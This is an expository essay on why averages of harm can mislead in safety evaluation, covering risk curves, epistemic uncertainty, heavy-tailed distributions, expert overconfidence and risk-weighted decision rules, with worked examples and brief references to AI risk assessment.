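# Tail outcomes and expected values in safety evaluation

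## What an average says about harm and what a distribution adds

A safety evaluation estimates the harm a technical system might do, so that people can decide whether to build, license or use it. Engineers evaluate reactors, dams, chemical plants and aircraft this way, and in the last few years AI companies and independent researchers have begun to attempt something similar for AI systems. Nobody knows beforehand whether a given system will cause an accident, so the estimate has to use probabilities. An evaluator can multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the products to get one number, the average harm to expect. The evaluator can instead report a distribution, which gives every possible size of harm and its probability.

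An average is a single number that allows almost any two systems to be compared. It also omits a lot, and people disagree about how much that matters. Part of the disagreement is only about words. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, lists eleven formal definitions of risk from the social sciences alone, including the probability of harm, the worst possible harm, the average harm and the spread of harm around its average. It therefore helps to define the measures first.

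### Two systems with the same average

Suppose that each year system A has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $10 million in harm, and system B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. Otherwise, they cause none. A real system would have many possible levels of harm between none and the worst case, but two outcomes per system are enough to show how the measures differ.

*Expected harm*, or the mean, is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For A that is 0.1 × $10 million, and for B it is 0.0001 × $10 billion. Both come to $1 million a year.

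A *central estimate* is a single best guess, such as the most likely value or the median (the level that harm has an even chance of exceeding). For both systems it is zero, because in most years no harm occurs. A central estimate can therefore be far below the mean, so it is worth checking whether a "best estimate" in a safety document is a central estimate or a mean.

A *quantile* is the level of harm that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. Bankers call it value at risk. The 95% quantile is $10 million for A, which is free of harm in only 90% of years, and zero for B, which is free of harm in 99.99% of them. B therefore ranks as safer by this measure, and would even if its accident cost $10 trillion. Above the 99.99% level the ranking reverses, because B's quantile rises from zero to $10 billion.

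*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average harm within a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In the worst 5% of years, A always causes $10 million in harm, so its CVaR is $10 million. For B, that 5% consists of a 0.01% chance of $10 billion in harm and a 4.99% chance of none, so its CVaR is 0.0001 × $10 billion ÷ 0.05, or $20 million. Unlike the quantile, CVaR reflects the size of B's accident, but the gap between A and B depends heavily on the share chosen. Over the worst 0.1% of years, A's CVaR stays at $10 million while B's rises to $1 billion. At 10% the two are equal, and at 100% CVaR is the mean.

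An *exceedance curve* plots the probability, or the yearly frequency, of harm at least as large as each given size. Engineers also call it a risk curve, or an F-N curve when the harm is a number of deaths, and statisticians call it a complementary cumulative distribution function. A's curve stays flat at 1 in 10 up to $10 million and then drops to zero. B's stays flat at 1 in 10,000 up to $10 billion. The far end of a curve, where the rare and most harmful outcomes lie, is the *tail*. All the other measures follow from the curve. The 95% quantile is the level of harm at which the curve falls through 5%, and expected harm is the area under the curve. For both A and B this area is a rectangle, and although A's is much taller and narrower than B's, the two areas are equal.

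| Measure, per year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 million | $1 million |
| Median and most likely harm | zero | zero |
| 95% quantile | $10 million | zero |
| 99.995% quantile | $10 million | $10 billion |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $10 million | $20 million |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Probability of at least $1 million in harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
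| Probability of at least $100 million in harm | zero | 1 in 10,000 |

All of these numbers are correct. The two systems tie on the mean and the median, B is safer by the 95% quantile, and A is safer by CVaR for any share below 10%. The Delft textbook keeps expected value as its primary definition of risk because the sum is exact for a given set of scenarios and, in money terms, is expressed in euros per year. It also recommends the risk curve as a companion, because a single value cannot show whether the total comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

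### Risk as a list of scenarios

The classic argument against treating the average as the risk comes from two American engineering consultants, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised each author to define the word in his own way and explain it clearly. Kaplan and Garrick proposed their own definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), published in the first issue of the society's journal.

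Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers is one line in a list, a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the complete list. To turn the list into a curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios from mildest to most severe and adds up the probabilities starting from the bottom, so that each line shows the probability of damage at least that great. If one plant could suffer both A's accident and B's (but never both in the same year), the last line would show $10 billion with a cumulative probability of 0.0001, and the line above it $10 million with 0.1001. Plotting these points gives a staircase. They then smooth it, because an entry such as "pipe break" covers a whole class of breaks with different sizes and slightly different damage, so the steps only approximate a continuous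 curve. The best-known curves of this kind at the time were those of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on accidents at nuclear power plants.

Kaplan and Garrick consider the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and would replace "times" with "and". Multiplication equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, which they call "clearly not the same thing at all". With several scenarios, multiplication gives the mean of the curve, but they define the risk as the curve itself. When there is more than one kind of damage, the curve becomes a surface. Their example, from a hearing on transporting spent nuclear fuel by rail, gives probabilities for each combination of number of people exposed and dose received. For one shipment over 1,000 miles, the chance that at least one person receives the smallest dose listed is about 1 in 85,000, and the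 chance that a thousand or more people receive the largest is about 1 in 234 million.

Someone who defends the average can accept this definition of expected value and still hold that decisions should be based on the mean. But the definition does require evaluators to list the possible outcomes and their probabilities before they can calculate the mean.

### When the frequencies themselves are uncertain

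Someone looking at a curve like B's may ask how anyone knows that the chance is 1 in 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick found that someone always asks how confident the analysts are in their curve. They thought the question was confused as worded, because they already used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence. But they saw a sound point behind it, and they explained it by separating two ideas that the word "probability" often covers. A *frequency* is the result of a repeated trial, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin. It is a fact about the world, even if nobody has carried out the tosses yet. A *probability* measures someone's state of knowledge. A person who has not seen the tosses can express what they know about the frequency by spreading probability over its possible values, with most of it near one half for an ordinary coin.

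Analysts have since come to distinguish *variation*, or aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from *uncertainty* proper, or epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the true frequencies. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a 1 in 6 chance and only the result of the next throw is unknown, but if it may be loaded, the chances are unknown too. Further study can reduce lack of knowledge, while chance is by definition irreducible. Abrahamsson (2002) draws this distinction in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a Swedish thesis on fire and industrial safety.

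The line between chance and lack of knowledge is less firm than the die suggests. A US National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on earthquake hazard agreed with the guidance that the classification depends on the analyst's model. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as striking at random across a region, which makes most of the uncertainty a matter of chance. The analyst can also model individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are all uncertain, which turns much of that uncertainty into lack of knowledge. The panel expected the mean hazard curve to be about the same either way, which is a point in favour of using the mean.

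Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition includes both kinds. They imagine running the proposed system many times and recording how often each scenario occurs. That record would give a single exceedance curve in terms of frequency. Since nobody has run the experiment, the analyst draws a family of such curves, each with a level of confidence. From the 90% curve, an analyst could say with 90% confidence that damage of a given size or greater occurs no more often than the curve shows. Averaging the family's frequencies at each size of damage recovers the single first-level curve, because the average is the probability of that damage.

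Suppose the analysts think System B's true rate is ten times as likely to be 1 in 100,000 a year as 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is 1 in 10,000, so the single curve and the expected harm of $1 million a year are the same as before. But the family now has two curves, with expected harms of $100,000 and $10 million a year. If the analysts used only their best guess about the rate, they would get the lower figure, which is a tenth of the mean.

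Kaplan and Garrick also claim that any two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves, and that the definition is objective in this sense. Practice falls well short of this. Abrahamsson studied about twenty Swedish risk analyses and found that their methods, models and basic assumptions varied so much that their results would be hard to compare.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

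A list of scenarios can include only those its writers thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had said they were worried about the accidents the analysts had failed to think of, not the ones in the analysis. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such a list is incomplete, but denied that this was an argument against reactors in particular, since an analysis of whatever society built instead would be just as incomplete. They propose adding a category called "other" to the list for everything the analysts have not thought of.

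They admit that adding a line for unlisted scenarios looks like a trick, but it turns a complaint into the numerical question of what probability belongs on that line. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no such scenario has happened yet, or it would already be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, converts the years without such an event into a probability curve for its frequency.

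Suppose similar systems have together operated for 1,000 years without an unlisted accident, and that the analysts beforehand considered every possible rate equally likely. There is still a 5% probability that the true rate is higher than about 3 in 1,000 a year. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the rate of B's accident, they would need about 30,000 years without an unlisted accident, or strong prior grounds for thinking the rate low. For a new technology, the bound is therefore loose at the low rates where catastrophes lie. This argument also covers only frequency. The analyst still has to enter some amount of damage on the "other" line, and can't estimate it from a record with no such accidents. Abrahamsson, writing two decades later and broadly in favour of Bayesian methods, still counted completeness among the kinds of uncertainty that are inherently hard to quantify.

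### Back to a single number

Decisions usually require a ranking, which curves do not always provide. When the curves of two designs cross, as those of A and B do, neither risk is simply greater than the other. Kaplan and Garrick concede that the decision maker can still rank the designs by choosing a utility function, which here assigns each amount of damage a value for how bad it is. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives one number for each curve. For a family of curves, averaging these numbers over the family again gives one number. Expected harm is the special case in which twice the damage is always twice as bad.

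They accept this as legitimate but advise caution, because the operation causes "a great loss of information". They would rather show the decision maker the two sets of curves, say how many dollars more one design costs, and ask whether the difference is worth it. Engineers have sometimes used whole curves in a similar way. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* describes a project team that compared the calculated risk of a site in Tokyo with the curves of engineering works around the world, assuming that society already accepts the safety of what it has built.

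Their formulas support using the average more than their prose does. Because the utility calculation is a weighted sum, averaging over the family first or last gives the same result. At the moment of choice, the second level therefore adds nothing for a person who maximises expected utility. They will make the same choice between A and B whether B's rate is known to be 1 in 10,000 or has ten-to-one odds of being 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

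The distribution matters a good deal just before the choice between A and B. Someone who cares only about expected harm and has to choose now expects $1 million a year in harm from either system. If a study could first establish B's true rate, they would choose B if the rate was low, with harm of $100,000 a year, and A if it was high, with harm of $1 million a year. Because the low rate is ten times as likely, the expected harm with the study is about $182,000 a year, less than a fifth of what it is without the study. If the evaluator had reported only the mean, readers could not have told that the study was worth paying for.

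Kaplan and Garrick also concede that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes one on only in return for something. A small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk, and a much larger one may be acceptable if it brings enough benefit or saves enough money. The money that would buy a safer reactor might prevent more harm if spent on car safety or drinking water. Neither a single number nor a complete curve is therefore enough to decide whether to go ahead, because the decision also depends on the other options and the costs and benefits of each.

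### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Building a family of curves takes time and money, and many decisions do not need one. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels of effort and asked when the most elaborate is justified. Abrahamsson describes each level. Here they are with system B as the example; the last uses the ten-to-one split from above.

| Level | What the analyst works out | Result for system B |
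|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | It could cause a very costly accident |
| 1 | The worst case | $10 billion |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $10 billion, or zero if 1 in 10,000 seems too remote to count |
| 3 | A best estimate or other central value | Zero (median) or $1 million a year (mean) |
| 4 | One distribution of harm | A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $10 billion, otherwise nothing |
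| 5 | A family of distributions | Ten to one that the chance is 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in 1,000 |

Naming the hazard is enough when avoiding it costs little and the decision is clear. The worst case is enough when knowing the largest possible loss would settle the decision, but Abrahamsson doubts that this happens often, because one can nearly always imagine something worse and less likely. Many engineers therefore use level 2, a plausible upper bound on the loss. Fire engineers, for instance, design public buildings around a severe but credible fire. Upper bounds are a poor basis for choosing between designs on a budget, because there is no way to tell whether the bounds for two designs are equally conservative, and no theoretical reason why ranking designs by upper bound should give the same order as ranking them by mean.

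Level 3 groups the mean with the median and the most likely value, although system B shows that they can be very far apart and that only the mean takes the rare accident into account. Level 4 includes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequencies and consequences from chains of component failures and human errors. A full level 4 analysis merges chance and lack of knowledge into one distribution, but Abrahamsson warns that the simplest form of the method uses best estimates for all its inputs, so the resulting distribution covers only chance. Level 5 keeps the two separate and produces Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves. One common technique for level 5 runs a full simulation inside every step of another simulation. According to figures Abrahamsson reproduces, this takes between 160,000 and 2.5 billion times as long as calculating a single estimate. He expected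 faster computers to make this matter less, and setting up the model often takes longer than running it.

Analysts get little guidance on choosing a level. In 2000, Abrahamsson reviewed the international standards for risk analysis and found that all of them stressed treating uncertainty carefully, but none explained how. A 2025 conference abstract, *Uncertainty Toolkit for Risk Analysis*, makes much the same criticism.

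AI evaluations mostly don't yet provide an estimate of average harm, let alone the probability of extreme harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk to AI and finds that published attempts to estimate AI risks largely measure what models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but doesn't include the likelihood or size of harm.

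### Reporting the tail and weighting it

Critics of the average tend to conflate a claim about reporting with a claim about choice. The first is that an evaluator should publish the distribution of harm, or at least enough of it to show the tail, rather than the mean alone. The second is that whoever decides should give the tail more weight than it already has in the mean. Paté-Cornell separates the two in her 2025 essay, where she insists that a risk analysis should rest on facts and stay independent of the decision maker's preferences, which enter only afterwards. In her account, expected value falls short because some decision makers, though not necessarily all, are risk-averse and give extremes more weight than the mean does.

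One can accept the first claim without the second. A regulator who wants only to minimise expected harm still has reason to ask for the distribution, to check where the mean came from and whether further study would be worthwhile. The second claim requires a stronger commitment. Someone who holds it would, at least in some cases, still choose system A over system B if A's expected harm rose to, say, $1.5 million a year, and would have to explain why avoiding a rare disaster is worth an extra $500,000 a year in expected harm.

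## How an average goes wrong when estimates are uncertain

Systems A and B came with exact probabilities. A real evaluator has to estimate probabilities, often from very little data, and the resulting average is more likely to be too low than too high. This is partly because people use a best guess where they need a mean. The record may also be too short to contain the worst events, and the analysis may be wrong.

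### Lopsided uncertainty

When System B's rate was uncertain, the best guess was a tenth of the mean. A similar gap appears whenever analysts know an accident rate only to within some factor, because a guess that is too low by a given factor misses by more accidents than one that is too high by the same factor. If the best guess is 1 in 100,000 a year, a true rate ten times higher adds 9 accidents per 100,000 years, while one ten times lower subtracts only 0.9.

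The usual model for this kind of uncertainty is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. It suits accident rates because a probabilistic risk assessment multiplies many uncertain factors. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and such a sum tends towards a bell curve.

To find the mean, write the quantity as its median times exp(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Averaging means weighting exp(σz) by the bell curve, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The combined exponent, σz − z²/2, equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The second term is just the same bell curve moved σ to the right, with an area of one, so only the first term is left:

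mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Analysts rarely state σ, but they often state a 95th percentile, as reactor analysts do when they put error bounds on a frequency. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, divided by 1.645. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If it is 100 times the median, σ is 2.80 and the mean is about 50 times the median. When the ratio exceeds about 220, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so an analyst can be 95% confident that a rate is below some bound even though its expected value is above that bound.

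Suppose the median rate is 1 in 100,000 a year and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000. The mean is then about 1 in 2,000, so an evaluator who multiplies the damage by the median rate understates expected harm by a factor of about 50. The error grows when several uncertain factors are multiplied together. With three independent factors, each with a 95th percentile 10 times its median, the product of the medians is about a nineteenth of the mean of the product.

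None of this is an objection to the mean, because a correctly computed mean already includes the tail. In the example with a mean of 1 in 2,000, the highest 5% of possible rates account for 88% of the mean, but a reader can't tell this from the mean alone.

The mean of a skewed distribution is also hard to judge from experience, because most outcomes are better than the mean. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives the chance that a lognormal outcome is milder than the mean as 69% when σ is 1 and 84% when σ is 2.

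### Harm that comes mostly from rare events

However wide it is, a lognormal distribution has a finite mean. Some distributions have a *heavy tail*, one that thins so slowly that rare extremes supply much of the mean or even make it infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size m, the probability of harm greater than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α sets how fast the tail thins. Harm ten times as large is a hundred times as rare when α is 2, but only ten times as rare when α is 1.

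Expected harm is the area under the exceedance curve. The curve stays at 1 up to m, so that part has area m. If α is greater than 1, the area beyond m is m/(α − 1), so expected harm is αm/(α − 1). If the tail is divided into tenfold steps, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, each step has 10^(1−α) times the area of the one before. When α is 1, every step adds the same area, and when α is less than 1, each step adds more than the last. In both cases the total grows without limit, so expected harm is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known theorem about climate policy on a related difficulty.

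The same formula gives the share of the total that comes from the worst events. The worst fraction p of events starts at size m × p^(−1/α). Events above that size also follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, so their average size is α/(α − 1) times the starting size. Multiplying that average by p and dividing by the overall mean gives their share of the total, p^(1−1/α).

| α | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of total harm from the worst 1% of events | Share of events below the mean |
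|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 93% |
| 1 or less | infinite | undefined | all |

At α = 1.1, the worst one event in a million accounts for about 28% of all the harm. Almost no accident record is long enough to include such an event.

The average of a record usually falls below the true mean when rare, extreme events supply much of that mean. Take a record of 1,000 events with α = 1.1. The worst 1 in 10,000 events supply 43% of the mean, but about nine records in ten contain none of them, and those records average about 57% of the true mean. The remaining records contain at least one and average about five times the true mean. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, calls the sample mean biased under these conditions in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Strictly, it isn't biased when the true mean is finite,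 since the rare overshoots balance the common shortfalls. But an evaluator has only one record, and its average will probably be too low.

### Extrapolating beyond the record

Taleb's advice is to estimate the shape of the distribution first and derive the mean from that, including the part of the tail that nobody has yet observed. He calls the result the "shadow" mean. To find the shape, statisticians use *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Its central result for this purpose is that, for most ordinary distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high enough threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. For outcomes above a threshold u, the probability of exceeding y is

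P(Y > y, given Y > u) = (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum. The analyst picks a threshold, fits β and ξ to the events above it, and uses the fitted formula to estimate the probability of events larger than any in the record. Some researchers now forecast rare outputs of language models this way. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses the formula in a toy model of AI disasters but has no data to fit it to.

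The accuracy of the fit is limited by the small number of extreme events it uses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded accidents cost more than $10 million, β is also $10 million, and the fitted ξ is 0.7. The standard error on ξ is then about 0.24, so 0.5 and 0.9 are both compatible with the data. About 1 accident in 51,000 costs more than $1 billion if ξ is 0.5, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if ξ is 0.9. The mean becomes infinite if ξ is 1 or more, which is only slightly more than one standard error above 0.7.

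An infinite mean can also be impossible, since no accident can kill more people than there are. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) deals with data that suggest an infinite mean even though the harm has a ceiling. Its method stretches the scale of harm so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fits the tail on the stretched scale, and converts the result back into a finite mean. That mean can depend a lot on the ceiling. For a plain Pareto tail with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million, capping the harm at $10 billion gives a mean of about $50 million, while capping it at $10 trillion gives about $420 million.

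Extrapolation also assumes that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones in the record. If a new design can fail in a way that no earlier design could, a curve fitted to past accidents gives no information about that failure.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Where the record is too short, engineers and physicists calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

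P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

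The reported figure has almost no influence on that total, which would still be 1 in a million if the report had calculated 1 in a trillion or called the disaster impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. A physical model can produce a probability that small, but no one can be that sure the model is right.

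The correction hardly matters for more ordinary risks. If the calculated rate is 1 in 10,000, as it is for System B, the same two guesses raise it by less than 1%.

To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers. Under that model, journals would retract an estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many such flaws never lead to a retraction, though they allow that the hard sciences may do better. They also distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a modelling error: the designers understood the theory but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

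Their closest case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. An influential analysis put the risk that it would start converting the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far greater than the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real gap. The safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody could have observed anything else. When they repaired the argument, their upper limit was lower, at 1 in a trillion per year. This shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety case, though such a flaw doesn't necessarily mean the machine is dangerous.

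That second point bears on the weakest part of the method, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider they suppose, as an illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming so low a figure without a substantive argument is overly bold. A physicist could answer that nobody has given a substantive argument for a higher figure either, and that most wild hypotheses about new machines turn out to be false. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it does isolate the term in dispute.

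A flaw could also mean the risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, correcting the flaw can lower it by at most 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that with no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two expected losses cancel. They then apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong and readers should take the 1 in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million.

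A second, independent argument is the best remedy. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example, this lowers the total probability from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. Full independence is hard to get, though, because analysts in one field share training, data and theory.

Reporting a full distribution does not avoid the problem. If a model is faulty, its exceedance curve is as faulty as its mean. The same is true of a family of curves if every curve contains the same mistake.

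### Experts' intervals are too narrow

Ord and colleagues had to guess how often an argument fails outright. There is firmer evidence that experts understate their own uncertainty, which is a milder fault.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old physical measurements with much more precise later ones, covering particle properties, nuclear magnetic moments and neutron scattering. Between 15% and 30% of the old values missed the new ones by more than two standard deviations, compared with about 5% expected if the stated errors had been right and followed a bell curve. About 5% missed by more than four, some 700 times the expected share, even though he had dropped the very worst misses. Population and energy forecasts did worse. For the measurements, a 95% interval had to extend 3.8 standard deviations either way to be accurate, instead of about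 2. For the forecasts, his approximate formula gives about 8.

Bailey's much larger study, *Not Normal* (2016), supports him. It examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. In medicine and in nuclear and particle physics, 16% to 18% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than two standard uncertainties, as did 35% in comparisons between laboratories. Between 2% and 12% disagreed by more than five, which should happen less than once in a million pairs. Bailey found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well but miss the occasional enormous one. In 1996, a German national laboratory published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and finding the cause took eight years.

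Economic forecasters show a similar but less uniform pattern. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 forecasts in which experts were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues studied 14,800 stock-market forecasts by chief financial officers. The officers' central forecasts were unbiased but their intervals were far too narrow, so a good central estimate is no evidence that the tails are right. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed found that when forecasters looked one to two years ahead, their squared errors averaged two to four times the variance they had stated. The evidence of overconfidence was weaker for inflation than for growth, and for forecasts less than three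 quarters ahead, forecasters were, if anything, too cautious.

Some researchers doubt that overconfidence is a general human trait. In *Wide of the Mark*, people judged chance events with known probabilities and gave distributions that were too wide. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* objects that most interval studies give people no good reason to state honest intervals. Rewarding them for being right 90% of the time would not help, since they could give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. This objection is somewhat persuasive for laboratory quizzes, but less so for the physicists in Shlyakhter's and Bailey's data, who published their error bars for rivals to check.

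Combining several experts' estimates can make the problem worse if the method hides their disagreement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and covers a range both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead spreads the result from 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. Cooke and colleagues tested both approaches on 530 experts and 580 quantities with known answers. The median of the combined distribution had a much smaller prediction error than the average of the experts' medians, so even someone who wants only a single number does better by collecting distributions first.

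Intervals that are too narrow make the mean of a lognormal distribution too low, because the mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Suppose analysts put the 95th percentile of an accident rate at 10 times the median and understate the variance of the logarithm by a factor of four, the top of Del Negro's range. The true σ is then 2.80 instead of 1.40, and the true mean is 50 times the median instead of 2.7 times. The analysts underestimate expected harm by a factor of 19 even though their median is correct.

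### How much anyone can know about the tail

Defenders of a single number reasonably reply that analysts know least about the tail of the distribution, so a published curve that runs out to 1 in a million may add false precision. Shlyakhter himself warns that 95% bounds are very sensitive to understated uncertainty.

In the lognormal example, with a median rate of 1 in 100,000 a year and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000, half of the mean comes from rates above roughly 1 in 40 a year. The distribution assigns those rates a probability of about 1 in 400. That probability follows from the choice of a lognormal shape, not from any analyst's judgment of the evidence. A different shape with the same median and 95th percentile would give a different mean.

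But the mean has this problem too. In the earlier example, correcting the understated variance multiplies the 95th percentile by 10, the mean by 19 and the 99.9th percentile by 76. The median doesn't change, but only because it doesn't depend on the tail. Since the mean does depend on the tail, an evaluator who distrusts the tail has no reason to trust the mean.

An evaluator who leaves the tail out is still making a judgement about it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, and argues that imprecise, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it supports a rough mean as much as a rough curve. On a curve, an evaluator can also mark where the data stop and show how the rest changes under another plausible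 shape.

Shlyakhter proposes widening stated uncertainties by a factor taken from past errors in a similar field. The right factor is hard to know. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) observes that experts who have heard that their intervals are too narrow may already have widened them. Shlyakhter therefore wants analysts to finish the standard calculation first, then apply the factor as a separate, clearly stated step, so that anyone who disagrees can undo it.

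## Whether a decision should give the tail extra weight

People who want the tail to count for more than it does in the mean have proposed very different ways of doing so. A useful way to compare them is to consider system A, which has a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing $10 million in harm, and system B, which has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 billion. Both have an expected harm of $1 million a year. The more extra weight someone gives the tail, the further A's expected harm can rise above that amount before they switch to B.

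### Counting large disasters as more than proportionally bad

The least radical proposal stays within *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice, and changes only the utility function, so that badness grows faster than harm. Suppose badness grows as harm to the power 1.2. B's accident is 1,000 times as large as A's but about 4,000 times as bad, which makes B about four times as bad as A overall. B would become the better choice only if A's accident grew until its expected harm exceeded about $3.2 million a year. The averaging stays the same, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident still counts for exactly 1/10,000 of the accident's badness.

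Giving large losses extra weight makes sense for money, since a firm that can absorb a loss of $10 million may go bankrupt if it loses $10 billion. It is harder to justify for deaths. If a scale treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as about 4,000 accidents that kill one person each, a regulator who used it would accept almost 3,000 more deaths to avoid the single large accident. The objection is that every death should count the same, because each victim loses just as much whether or not others die that day.

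The best reason to give the tail extra weight is that a large accident does damage beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a region or end an industry. Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that some researchers argue human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people, because it would also destroy humanity's whole future. An evaluator can add such losses to the consequences of each scenario and still count every death equally. But also applying the exponent to the number of deaths would count the same losses twice. Regulators who set stricter limits for large nuclear accidents need a justification of this kind.

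Irreversible harm is also worse than reversible harm of the same size, because it removes the chance to change course after learning more. But precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that letting greenhouse gases accumulate may prove a hugely expensive mistake, but so may investing massively in carbon-free technology that turns out to be partly unnecessary.

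### Changing the averaging itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the value and probability of each. Only one of those outcomes will happen, and a cautious person can reasonably give the worse ones more influence than their probabilities alone would. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a system with one possible accident, of harm H and probability p, the result is

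weighted harm = H × (1 − r(1 − p))

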